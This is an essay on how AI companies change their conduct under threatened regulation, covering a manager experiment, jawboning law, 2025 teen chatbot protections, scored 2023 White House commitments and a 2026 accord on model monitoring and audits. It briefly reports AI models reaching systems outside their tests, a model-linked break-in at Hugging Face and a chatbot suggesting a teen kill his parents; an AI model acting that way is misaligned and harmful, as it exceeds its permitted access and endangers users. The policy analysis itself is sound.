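Anticipatory compliance is a change a company makes to its conduct because it expects a rule that does not yet bind it. The company may hope to prevent the rule, or it may be preparing for one it thinks is coming anyway. A company trying to prevent a law needs legislators to notice the change, so it will probably publicise it and present it as proof that no law is necessary. A company preparing for a law can work quietly, for instance by hiring compliance staff or redesigning a product before the deadline. It may come to support the law, because once it has paid to meet a standard, it may want its competitors to pay too.

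The two motives lead to different predictions when a bill dies. A company that acted to prevent the law has less reason to keep the change if legislators lose interest, and the first promises it drops will probably be those that are expensive to keep and easy to abandon. If the sponsor plans to reintroduce the bill, the company is likely to keep the change and publicize it. A company that was preparing for the law is likely to consider whether a similar one is coming anywhere it does business. One failed state bill won't matter much if the European Union is about to impose the same duty. If no such law is coming, the company will probably stop spending on preparation, although it may keep systems it has already paid for.

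Simple prevention only partly explains the credit card case. Card companies could have raised their rates again once the threat had faded by April 1992, but rates kept falling for several years. Competition better explains the continued fall. A change can also outlast its original motive because customers have grown used to it or because reversing it would bring the critics back. A company's behaviour after a bill dies is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence of its motive. AI companies' 2023 promises to the White House, for example, could have served either purpose.

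Preparing for regulation seems to be a common argument inside companies for spending on AI safety and fairness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, reports that staff working on these subjects often cite existing and expected laws, such as the EU's AI Act before it applied, to get money and support from their employers. The argument works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Even when it succeeds, though, staff can't know whether the company would have spent the money anyway.

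### An experiment on managers

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on US managers that is the closest thing to a direct test of how companies respond to proposed AI rules. An earlier version by the same four researchers, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives more detail. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar later co-led the expert group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047.

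The researchers ran an online survey in August 2019 and received 2,610 responses. They excluded people who were not managers, worked for businesses with fewer than 50 employees or had not paid attention, which left 1,245 managers in healthcare, retail and transport. All read a short introduction about businesses adopting AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each manager to read about one of four kinds of regulation, or to a control group that read about bias, safety and privacy with no mention of law.

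One group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress that April, which would have made large companies assess their AI systems and disclose the results. Another read about the federal agency that oversaw their industry. A third was reminded of existing laws on negligence and employment, and the fourth read about California's new privacy law. The managers then gave the number of business processes in which they would use AI the following year and rated the importance of several ethical issues.

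| Regulation that managers read about | Processes in which they planned to use AI, compared with the control group | Issues they rated as more important |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | 0.55 fewer, a drop of about 16% | Safety |
| Their industry's regulator | A smaller drop that could be chance | Safety, bias and transparency |
| Existing laws | A drop at least as large as for the Act | Safety and privacy |
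| California's privacy law | A drop, but clear only after adjusting for differences between managers | Safety and privacy |

Managers who read about the Act also wanted to devote 3 percentage points more of their AI budget to planning a strategy, mainly by spending less on staff training and AI software. None of the four texts made managers more concerned about the effect of AI on jobs. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* also reports that the trade-off between greater ethical concern and lower adoption was sharper in small firms.

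A reminder of existing law reduced plans to use AI at least as much as the proposed Act did, so the effect may come from thinking about legal trouble of any kind. The managers also read that the Act would take effect in 2020, although Congress had not passed it, so they were responding to a law that seemed to be coming and that they could not stop. The experiment therefore tests how companies prepare for a law they expect, and it cannot show whether they behave better in order to prevent one.

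The managers' answers may not predict what their companies did. Someone who has just read about safety rules may call safety important because that seems to be the right answer, and a company that uses AI in fewer processes does not necessarily use it more safely. The managers mostly worked for companies that might buy or use AI, whereas SB 1047 and its successors apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. The survey was also conducted in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and covered image recognition, language processing and other machine learning.

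No newer experiment appears to have repeated the test with current AI. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,000 managers in the US and UK, but showed them videos about productivity and job losses. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) measured behaviour as well as stated intentions. It told German tax advisers how much of their work AI could automate, and their plans to adopt AI rose by 13%. It then tracked their job advertisements for several months and found no effect. The advisers had not said they would change their hiring, so this doesn't show that they failed to act on their plans. A similar study of regulation could check whether companies that heard about a bill later hired safety staff or published test results.

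### Should officials govern by threat?

Threats that work may still be wrong, but Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends government agencies' use of them when an industry is changing quickly. If an agency writes a binding rule at that stage, a poor guess may stay in law for years. If it does nothing, it has no influence while the industry forms its habits. A warning can shape conduct, and officials can revise it as they learn more. Wu thinks threats are much harder to justify in settled industries, where officials know enough to write proper rules.

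One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including people's freedom to use the applications they chose. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company paid $15,000 to end the investigation without admitting wrongdoing.

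Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that Wu offers a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can hold a public inquiry, as the FCC did three years after Powell's speech, or start writing a rule and drop it if it proves unnecessary. Courts later found that the FCC had no authority to impose internet rules of this kind, so Powell's speech had let it enforce something it could not lawfully have ordered. Brito also asks how officials who don't understand an industry can know it needs intervention.

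That last objection is stronger against threats meant to force a particular product design than against threats meant to obtain information. Uncertainty about a new AI model's dangers is a good reason to press its developer to test it and publish the results, but a poor reason to insist on one technical safeguard. An inquiry may produce better facts than a threat, but companies can carry on as before until it ends, which is a long time in an industry that changes every few months.

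Halfteck also objected that a committee chair who gets results with a threat does not need a majority, cannot face a veto and leaves the courts no statute to review. In 2006, Halfteck concluded that in the long run the damage from bypassing these safeguards always outweighs the benefits, and proposed temporary legislation instead, with a stated aim, a delayed start and an expiry date. But Halfteck did not measure the damage, and the conclusion seems too harsh for threats made at a public hearing, where, unlike in private, other legislators can object and reporters can ask whether the company gave in.

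### Secret threats and the limits of US law

Álvarez Ugarte argues that most pressure on internet companies is private. *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over the Biden administration's dealings with social media companies, forced the government to hand over its communications with them. Álvarez Ugarte examined the 92 events from 2021 that the trial judge described and found that 67 (73%) were emails, calls or meetings that outsiders could not see at the time. The case is unusual, and critics say the judge misrepresented some of the exchanges, so the percentage may not apply to other industries. But public statements alone would clearly have given a poor picture of the pressure on these companies.

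Secrecy allows officials to get what they could not have obtained openly. After Congress failed to pass SOPA and PIPA, two bills against online copyright infringement, major internet companies adopted some of the same measures in private agreements. Opponents had defeated the bills in public but had no such chance to contest the agreements. Such agreements also make it hard to measure what failed bills achieve, because a bill's most important effect may be a deal that nobody announces.

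In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech allows officials to criticise companies and try to persuade them, but not to coerce them into suppressing speech that the government could not lawfully ban. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), after a Rhode Island commission had warned book distributors about titles it considered objectionable. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator of threatening insurers with regulatory penalties to make them cut ties with the group because of its views, and the Court unanimously held that officials may not make such threats.

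Lower courts have disagreed about when informal government pressure, usually called "jawboning", goes beyond persuasion. Lakier, in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, describes two tests they have used. One depends on whether the official intended to coerce, the other on whether the threat was strong enough to overwhelm the company. Lakier argues that *Vullo* settled the question in favour of intent, so even a weak or unsuccessful threat is unlawful if an official makes it to suppress protected speech. But the Court did not expressly reject the other test, so some judges may continue to use it.

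A single legislator usually has less power to coerce a company than a regulator does. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon urging it to stop promoting a book about Covid. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court declined to treat her letter as an unlawful threat, partly because one senator could not punish the company alone. Legislators can also threaten ordinary regulation. A senator can tell AI developers that Congress will require safety tests unless they start testing, since proposing laws is part of a senator's job. A senator who threatened a company with penalties unless its chatbot stopped expressing a lawful political opinion would have a much weaker legal defense.

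These limits are hard to enforce. A company that depends on officials' goodwill has good reason not to sue, and the people whose speech it removes may never learn about the threat. The people who challenged the Biden administration lost in the Supreme Court in 2024, despite having thousands of messages as evidence, because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had caused the restrictions they complained of. According to Álvarez Ugarte, courts outside the US have not treated threats of regulation as a constitutional problem.

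Álvarez Ugarte therefore proposes that governments record officials' communications with companies and publish them regularly, especially when other people's rights are at stake. Officials could still apply pressure, but the public could see what they asked for. People may be less frank, though, when they expect others to read their messages, and some would switch to unrecorded phone calls. Delaying publication would reduce the first problem but not the second. The records would also help show why companies changed their conduct, because an internal reply to a senator's demand is better evidence of motive than a press release.

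## Have AI companies changed their conduct under legislative pressure?

In autumn 2025 three companies restricted how teenagers could use their chatbots, while Congress and California were considering rules on the subject. If threats of legislation work on AI companies, they should have worked here, because politicians in both parties wanted much the same thing and a company could act without waiting for its rivals. But bereaved parents were also suing, a federal regulator was asking questions, and reporters had obtained internal documents. Any of these could have led to the same changes even if legislators had done nothing.

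### The pressure on chatbot companies in 2025

Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, faced the first lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and two Texas families sued that December. The Texas families alleged that a chatbot had suggested to a teenager that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). In August 2025, Reuters exposed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI.

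| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Reuters reports that Meta's rules let chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children |
| 15 August | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into Meta |
| 26 August | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI, which says it will add parental controls |
| 2 September | OpenAI promises the controls within a month |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children |
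| 16 September | OpenAI announces a separate ChatGPT experience for teenagers. Hours later, a Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on chatbots |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches its parental controls |
| 13 October | California's governor signs SB 243, a companion-chatbot law, and vetoes the stricter AB 1064 |
| 17 October | Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters |
| 28 October | Senators introduce the GUARD Act |
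| 29 October | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s |

Press questions, rather than legislative pressure, prompted Meta's first change. The company deleted the offending passages after Reuters asked about them, before the article appeared and before Hawley had reacted. Nolan reports that a Meta spokesperson said the examples were inaccurate and the company had removed them.

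Two weeks after the article, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or romance with teenagers. In October it announced that parents would be able to block their children from chatting with AI characters. By then the company had heard from Hawley, dozens of state attorneys general and the FTC, so it is much harder to say who prompted these steps. Meta planned to introduce the parental controls in Britain, Canada and Australia as well as the US, which suggests it was responding to more than one country's legislators.

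### Did the Senate hearing change OpenAI's plans or only the date?

OpenAI announced its teen-safety plans just hours before the hearing, according to Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens*. Garcia, Raine's father and a mother from one of the Texas families testified at the hearing. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told reporters that companies often make a big announcement just before a hearing that is likely to embarrass them.

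OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) describes the parental controls as "previously shared" and repeats that they would arrive by the end of the month. Parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers', turn off features such as memory and receive a notification if ChatGPT detected acute distress. OpenAI had first promised parental controls on the day Raine's parents sued. The lawsuit and its news coverage therefore explain that decision much better than the hearing does.

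Only one of the parental controls, the option to set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT, was new on the day of the hearing. OpenAI also announced a larger project that day to predict whether each user was under 18. ChatGPT would treat users as minors if their age was uncertain, and adults could prove their age to unlock the standard version. OpenAI is unlikely to have conceived this project for a single hearing, since the project needed a working system to estimate age and did not begin a general rollout until January 2026. But the company could easily have timed the announcement for the hearing, and may have added the blackout hours to have more to offer.

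OpenAI did not cite the hearing as a reason. It wrote that it had been expanding its conversations with "experts, advocacy groups and policymakers" over the previous two weeks. In a separate post, Sam Altman wrote that the company put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom because "minors need significant protection". That reason applied equally a year earlier, so it does not explain why OpenAI acted in September 2025.

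Pending bills may also have influenced the age-prediction plan. California's legislature had passed both of its chatbot bills the week before, and the governor had yet to decide on them. SB 243, which he later signed, requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. A bill that needs only a signature is a stronger threat than a hearing, and both bills gave companies a reason to find out which users were minors. But the FTC's inquiry and the Raine lawsuit gave OpenAI the same reason.

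The hearing therefore probably determined little more than the date of the announcement. That still had some value, because it put OpenAI's plans on the public record in time for parents and senators to respond.

### Character.AI's ban and the GUARD Act

On 28 October Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act with three other senators. It would require companies to verify every user's age, bar minors from companion chatbots and have their chatbots regularly disclose that they are not human. A company that knowingly offered minors a chatbot that encouraged suicide or drew them into sexual conversation could face a criminal fine of up to $100,000.

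The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. It also introduced a system for checking ages and said it would build other activities for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with its characters.

Character.AI could hardly have prepared all this in a day, so the bill's introduction did not cause the decision. The company could have acted because it expected such a bill, since senators usually discuss a text with colleagues and interested groups before they introduce it. It also had an earlier warning in California's AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. The governor vetoed that bill partly because he feared it would amount to a ban.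 Sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI imposed its own ban. If the company had wanted only to prevent AB 1064, it would have had no reason to act after the veto.

Character.AI attributed the change at least partly to questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter when chatting with its characters. It also cited recent news reports and said it wanted to set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety". These reasons are fairly credible, since a company has little to gain by admitting that regulators' questions influenced it. But the company did not mention the lawsuits against it, perhaps because its lawyers did not want to link a safety measure to the families' claims.

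The lawsuits probably mattered at least as much as the regulators. In May 2025 a federal judge had refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case, so Character.AI faced a possible jury trial. The company also had relatively little to lose from the ban, since it said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users.

Comparing Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI also suggests that lawsuits mattered more than pressure from the FTC or Congress. All three companies received the FTC's order, and the GUARD Act would have covered companion chatbots from any company. Only Character.AI, which faced the most lawsuits over harm to children, ended open-ended chat for minors that autumn. This is weak evidence, because there are only three companies and Character.AI also depended almost entirely on companion chat. Restricting teenagers' use would have affected much less of Meta's or OpenAI's business.

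The table gives the author's own judgement of who deserves credit for each change.

| Change in 2025 | Most likely main cause | Legislators' probable contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Meta deletes its rules on romantic chat | Questions from Reuters | None |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | The Raine lawsuit and its press coverage | Small |
| OpenAI plans age prediction | Lawsuits, the FTC and California's bills, in unknown proportions | The date of the announcement, and perhaps part of the decision |
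| Meta plans parental controls | Press reports and several investigations | Unclear |
| Character.AI bans open-ended chat for minors | Lawsuits and questions from regulators | Some, by making a legal ban seem likely |

Legislators also contributed to the pressure from regulators and courts, so a strict division of credit among the three would understate the legislators' role. Congress passed the law that gives the FTC its powers, and a Senate hearing gave a national audience to three of the families who were suing.

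### What happened to the measures in 2026

The companies kept the main measures and sometimes went further. In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction, and Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. That month, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle lawsuits brought by Garcia and several other families.

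Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. In December, when it announced the auction of its platform, the company said the service would continue but it would not transfer to the buyer the accounts or data of under-18s, whom the ban had excluded.

The GUARD Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. State legislators passed several laws on the same subject, companion chatbots, in the first half of 2026.

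Those laws make it hard to tell from the companies' later behaviour why they acted in 2025. A company that only wanted to prevent the GUARD Act might relax its rules once the bill lapsed. But California's law has applied since January 2026 and there are similar laws elsewhere, so a company that keeps its protections now is mostly just complying with the law.

The measures did not end the companies' legal troubles. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, Tech Policy Press reported that month. Parents can see that a blackout setting exists, but they cannot easily find out how often age prediction mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult. When Character.AI announced its ban, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called it a "good first step" but pointed out that the company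 had not explained how it would verify ages.

### How well did companies keep their 2023 promises?

Many of the promises that AI companies have made to governments concern tests, security and staff that only insiders can see. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary public commitments to the White House, which no law obliged them to keep. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

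The executive branch secured these promises under the threat of regulation. When the White House announced the second group, it said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action" while working with companies on steps they could take immediately (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

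The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other five commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, ways to identify AI-generated content, public reports on models, research on risks to society, and the use of AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

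Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. A company received 1 if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator and 0 if they did not. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and discussed disagreements with the rest of the team.

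The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it also had the least time before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of December 2024. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
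|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies scored full marks because they made no such models |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right. Of the 16 companies, eleven scored zero, three met two of the three indicators and none met all three, so the remaining two must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

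Companies did even worse on some individual indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Every company reported what its models could do, but they would probably have done this without any promise because it helps sell the models.

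### What the scores leave out

The researchers scored companies only on what the companies had published about themselves. A zero for model weight security may mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security and did not want to describe it to thieves. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, so silence on the others did not necessarily break a promise. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers did not check companies' claims against news reports or outside audits.

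The researchers also had to decide what vague promises meant. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76%. Because there were only two possible scores, they would have agreed about half the time by scoring at random, so the results depended considerably on judgement. Wang and colleagues were generous in unclear cases. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

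The scores also cannot show that the promises changed what companies did, because there is no score from before July 2023 and no comparable group of companies that refused to sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first signatories scored higher because their existing practices were already closer to the commitments, but those companies may instead have worked harder to keep their word.

The researchers recommend that future commitments define precisely what counts as meeting them, suit each company's business and let the public verify the results. For example, companies could publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they had done on each promise. The next White House agreement was a chance to use this advice.

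### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House's later announcements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023 but did not sign the accord.

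*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. First, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and ensure that models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

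In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord created no legal duties, though according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

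The accord may have changed less than the ceremony suggested. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. For instance, leading developers already had controls meant to stop their models from launching cyberattacks, but these had sometimes failed, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. Promising such controls therefore adds little unless someone checks that they work, so the outside auditor is the most important of the four layers.

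### Was Congress behind the accord?

The accord came the day reporters learned that bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled, and the day before Hawley's hearing on AI agents. That month, senators had been discussing government auditors and proof of reasonable precautions, and the accord calls for milder versions of both. Companies that wanted to avoid a law had a clear reason to sign.

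But there are other good explanations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests, so they needed to reassure customers whatever Congress did. They also had strong commercial reasons to cooperate with the president. The threat from Congress was weak by then, since Trump had already said that existing powers were enough. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House event and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

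State law probably gave the companies a firmer reason to prepare. The signatories that fall under the Illinois law will need an independent auditor from 2028 anyway. The first parts of that law and New York's RAISE Act take effect the day after the accord's first deadlines. The dates may be a coincidence, but these companies agreed to something that at least one state had already decided to require.

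### What senators and safety groups thought was missing

At Hawley's hearing, Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said lawmakers increasingly understood that they could not rely on voluntary commitments and had to make sure these were "not just empty declarations". Roll Call reports that Blumenthal urged support for a Hawley bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. The accord includes neither government testing nor the new liability that Hawley proposed.

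Safety groups had asked for more before the accord existed. Twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, in a letter posted on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). They wanted the government to set binding safety standards with compulsory independent audits, and states to remain free to go further than federal law. They argued that voluntary transparency could "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The accord meets only part of one of these demands, since it provides for independent audits but does not make them compulsory.

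Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a serious problem for the audits, because a company could ask an auditor to check only whether its staff followed its procedures, and the auditor could truthfully approve the company even if those procedures were inadequate.

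### Which promises outsiders can check

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the White House published five commitments with deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last two columns below are the author's own assessment.

| Commitment | Deadline | What outsiders could check | What they would have to trust |
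|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company announces a team | The team's resources and its power to stop a release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it | What the auditor may examine and what it finds |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | The roadmap and whether later dates slip | Whether the controls work |
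| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards | How strict the standards are and whether staff follow them |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Who sits on the committee, if the company publishes it | What the committee learns and does |

The deadlines make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments, at least about timing. By early January anyone will be able to ask each company for its roadmap and its auditor's name, and a refusal would be informative. But the White House set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan notes, so a company could meet its deadline by signing a contract for an audit that takes years. The wording on board committees is weaker still, because a company need only "aim" to hold a meeting.

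None of the five commitments requires a company to publish an audit's results. The White House could fix this without a law by asking for a public summary of what the auditor examined, what access it had and which problems remain. Companies could withhold security details that would help an attacker, as they already can in the frameworks California requires. It would also help to know who wrote the standards the auditor used. According to Deutscher, the startup AIUC has published a framework for AI audits. It developed the framework with input from several AI companies, which may make it practical but also lenient.

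A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company lies about keeping it. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the tests and reports companies promised in 2023 would produce documents the agency could use as evidence. At the September 2026 hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the same FTC power, along with state injury law, could be used to hold AI companies accountable.

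The FTC would find it easier to act against a company that announced an auditor it had never hired than against one that promised "robust" safeguards and had poor ones, because the second company could argue that it considered them robust. Enforcement also depends on whether officials want it. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the FTC in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. He should know what they promised, but taking one of them to court would mean admitting that an agreement he had worked on had failed.

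## Can debate without law make matters worse?

The September 2026 accord has no legal force, and it could do harm if it convinced people that the government had dealt with AI's dangers. A hearing might mislead the public in the same way. Weak promises may also take the place of a stronger law, and a failed bill may leave its opponents better organised. Most of the evidence for false reassurance and for weak promises displacing law comes from other industries. Opponents' organising is easier to track in AI itself, because US companies must report much of their political spending.

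### Do hearings and promises calm the public?

*Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), an article by the political scientist Murray Edelman, tries to explain why people often stop pressing for regulation that has done little for them. Edelman argued that some groups want resources from politics, such as money or the freedom to act, while others want symbols, meaning signs that someone has brought a threat under control. An industry is small and organised, and knows which clause of a law will cost it money. The wider public is unorganised and has little information, so it may relax once the government appears to have acted. Both groups can then be satisfied, although only the industry has received anything tangible.

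Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, used the state commissions that approve gas and electricity prices as an example of how government reassures people. Customers would protest if an unsupervised private company raised its prices every year or two, but few protest when a commission permits the same increases. Economists had found that the commissions typically did little to keep prices low. Edelman thought reassurance worked best when many people were anxious and the facts were hard to judge. Both conditions apply to AI. Edelman did not think officials had to be lying, since the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them.

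Anyone can call a policy symbolic, so the theory needs a test. Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), a blog post by the economist Arnold Kling, applied Edelman's idea to Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up a federal agency to protect borrowers. Kling expected Warren to reassure the public while the banks kept the real benefits. A reader replied that if Warren was only a symbol, the banks had no reason to fight her. The agency later obtained roughly $20 billion in refunds and other relief for consumers, so the reader seems to have been right. By this test, SB 1047 was more than a symbol, because several companies fought it hard. The accord looks more symbolic, though companies may also welcome a useful measure that they already comply with.

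Edelman wrote mainly about laws that governments had passed and then barely enforced. A failed bill fits his theory poorly, because a veto shows people that they did not get the protection they wanted. He also accepted that official acts can arouse people as well as calm them. The bereaved parents who testified to the Senate in September 2025 probably alarmed more viewers than they reassured. A voluntary agreement signed at the White House fits the theory much better.

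To show that such an accord falsely reassures people about AI, researchers would need to find that people who heard about it wanted a law less, although the danger had not changed. They could randomly assign people to three groups. One would read about the accord, another only about the incidents that preceded it, and the third about both the accord and the fact that nobody can enforce it. If support for a law fell in both groups that read about the accord, the accord would be reassuring even people who knew its limits. If support fell only in the group that wasn't told the accord is unenforceable, the reassurance would depend on people overestimating the accord. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

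Opinion polls offer indirect evidence, and they show little sign that hearings and promises have calmed the public. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026 voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for regulation, but a poll by the survey company Verasight points the same way. In its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 80% of adults favoured letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Many also seem unlikely to accept a company's promise as a solution. Asked about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

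Other countries may differ. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between ways of regulating AI. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, whether the AI was for workplaces, policing or warfare. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

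People can also want a law without pressing for one. Edelman pointed out that people can be quiet because they are satisfied or indifferent, or because they think protest is futile. Many of the Californians polled about SB 1047 said the bill would not affect their vote. That looks like indifference, but hearings did not necessarily cause it.

### Can a modest promise displace a stronger law?

In the models of voluntary action described earlier, companies can prevent a law because the people who want it will settle for less. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on three groups that demand environmental rules: voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of Audubon, a bird conservation group. Relatively modest voluntary company programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter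 government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

The results for activists and officials matter most. These groups know more about the subject than voters do, so a modest programme should be less likely to satisfy them, and they have more influence over whether a law passes. But a fall in support for regulation does harm only if it makes a useful law less likely, and how much harm it does also depends on what the voluntary programme achieves.

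Let *M* be the reduction in harm that a law would bring and *V* the reduction from a voluntary promise. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a law without the promise and *p*₁ the lower chance with it. If the law would replace the promise, the promise leaves the public worse off on average when

$$p_1M + (1-p_1)V < p_0M$$

The figures in the table are invented, and the law would reduce harm by 50 units in each case.

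| Chance of a law without the promise | Chance with the promise | Reduction from the promise | Expected reduction without the promise | Expected reduction with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 40% | 20% | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 10% | 5% | 10 | 5 | 12 |

In the first row, the promise halves the chance of a law and achieves too little to make up for it. In the third row, the same promise also halves the chance of a law, but the public gains because a law was unlikely anyway. The accord is closer to the third row because President Trump had already suggested that he would not sign a safety bill, so the accord was unlikely to displace one in 2026. It could do more harm later if a new president or Congress treated it as a reason not to legislate.

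Voluntary action can also increase support for a law. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found across two studies that when a company announced it was adopting a disputed practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs, support for proposed legislation requiring that practice could rise. The effect depended on people's politics. It may occur because people notice a problem when a company changes its conduct in response.

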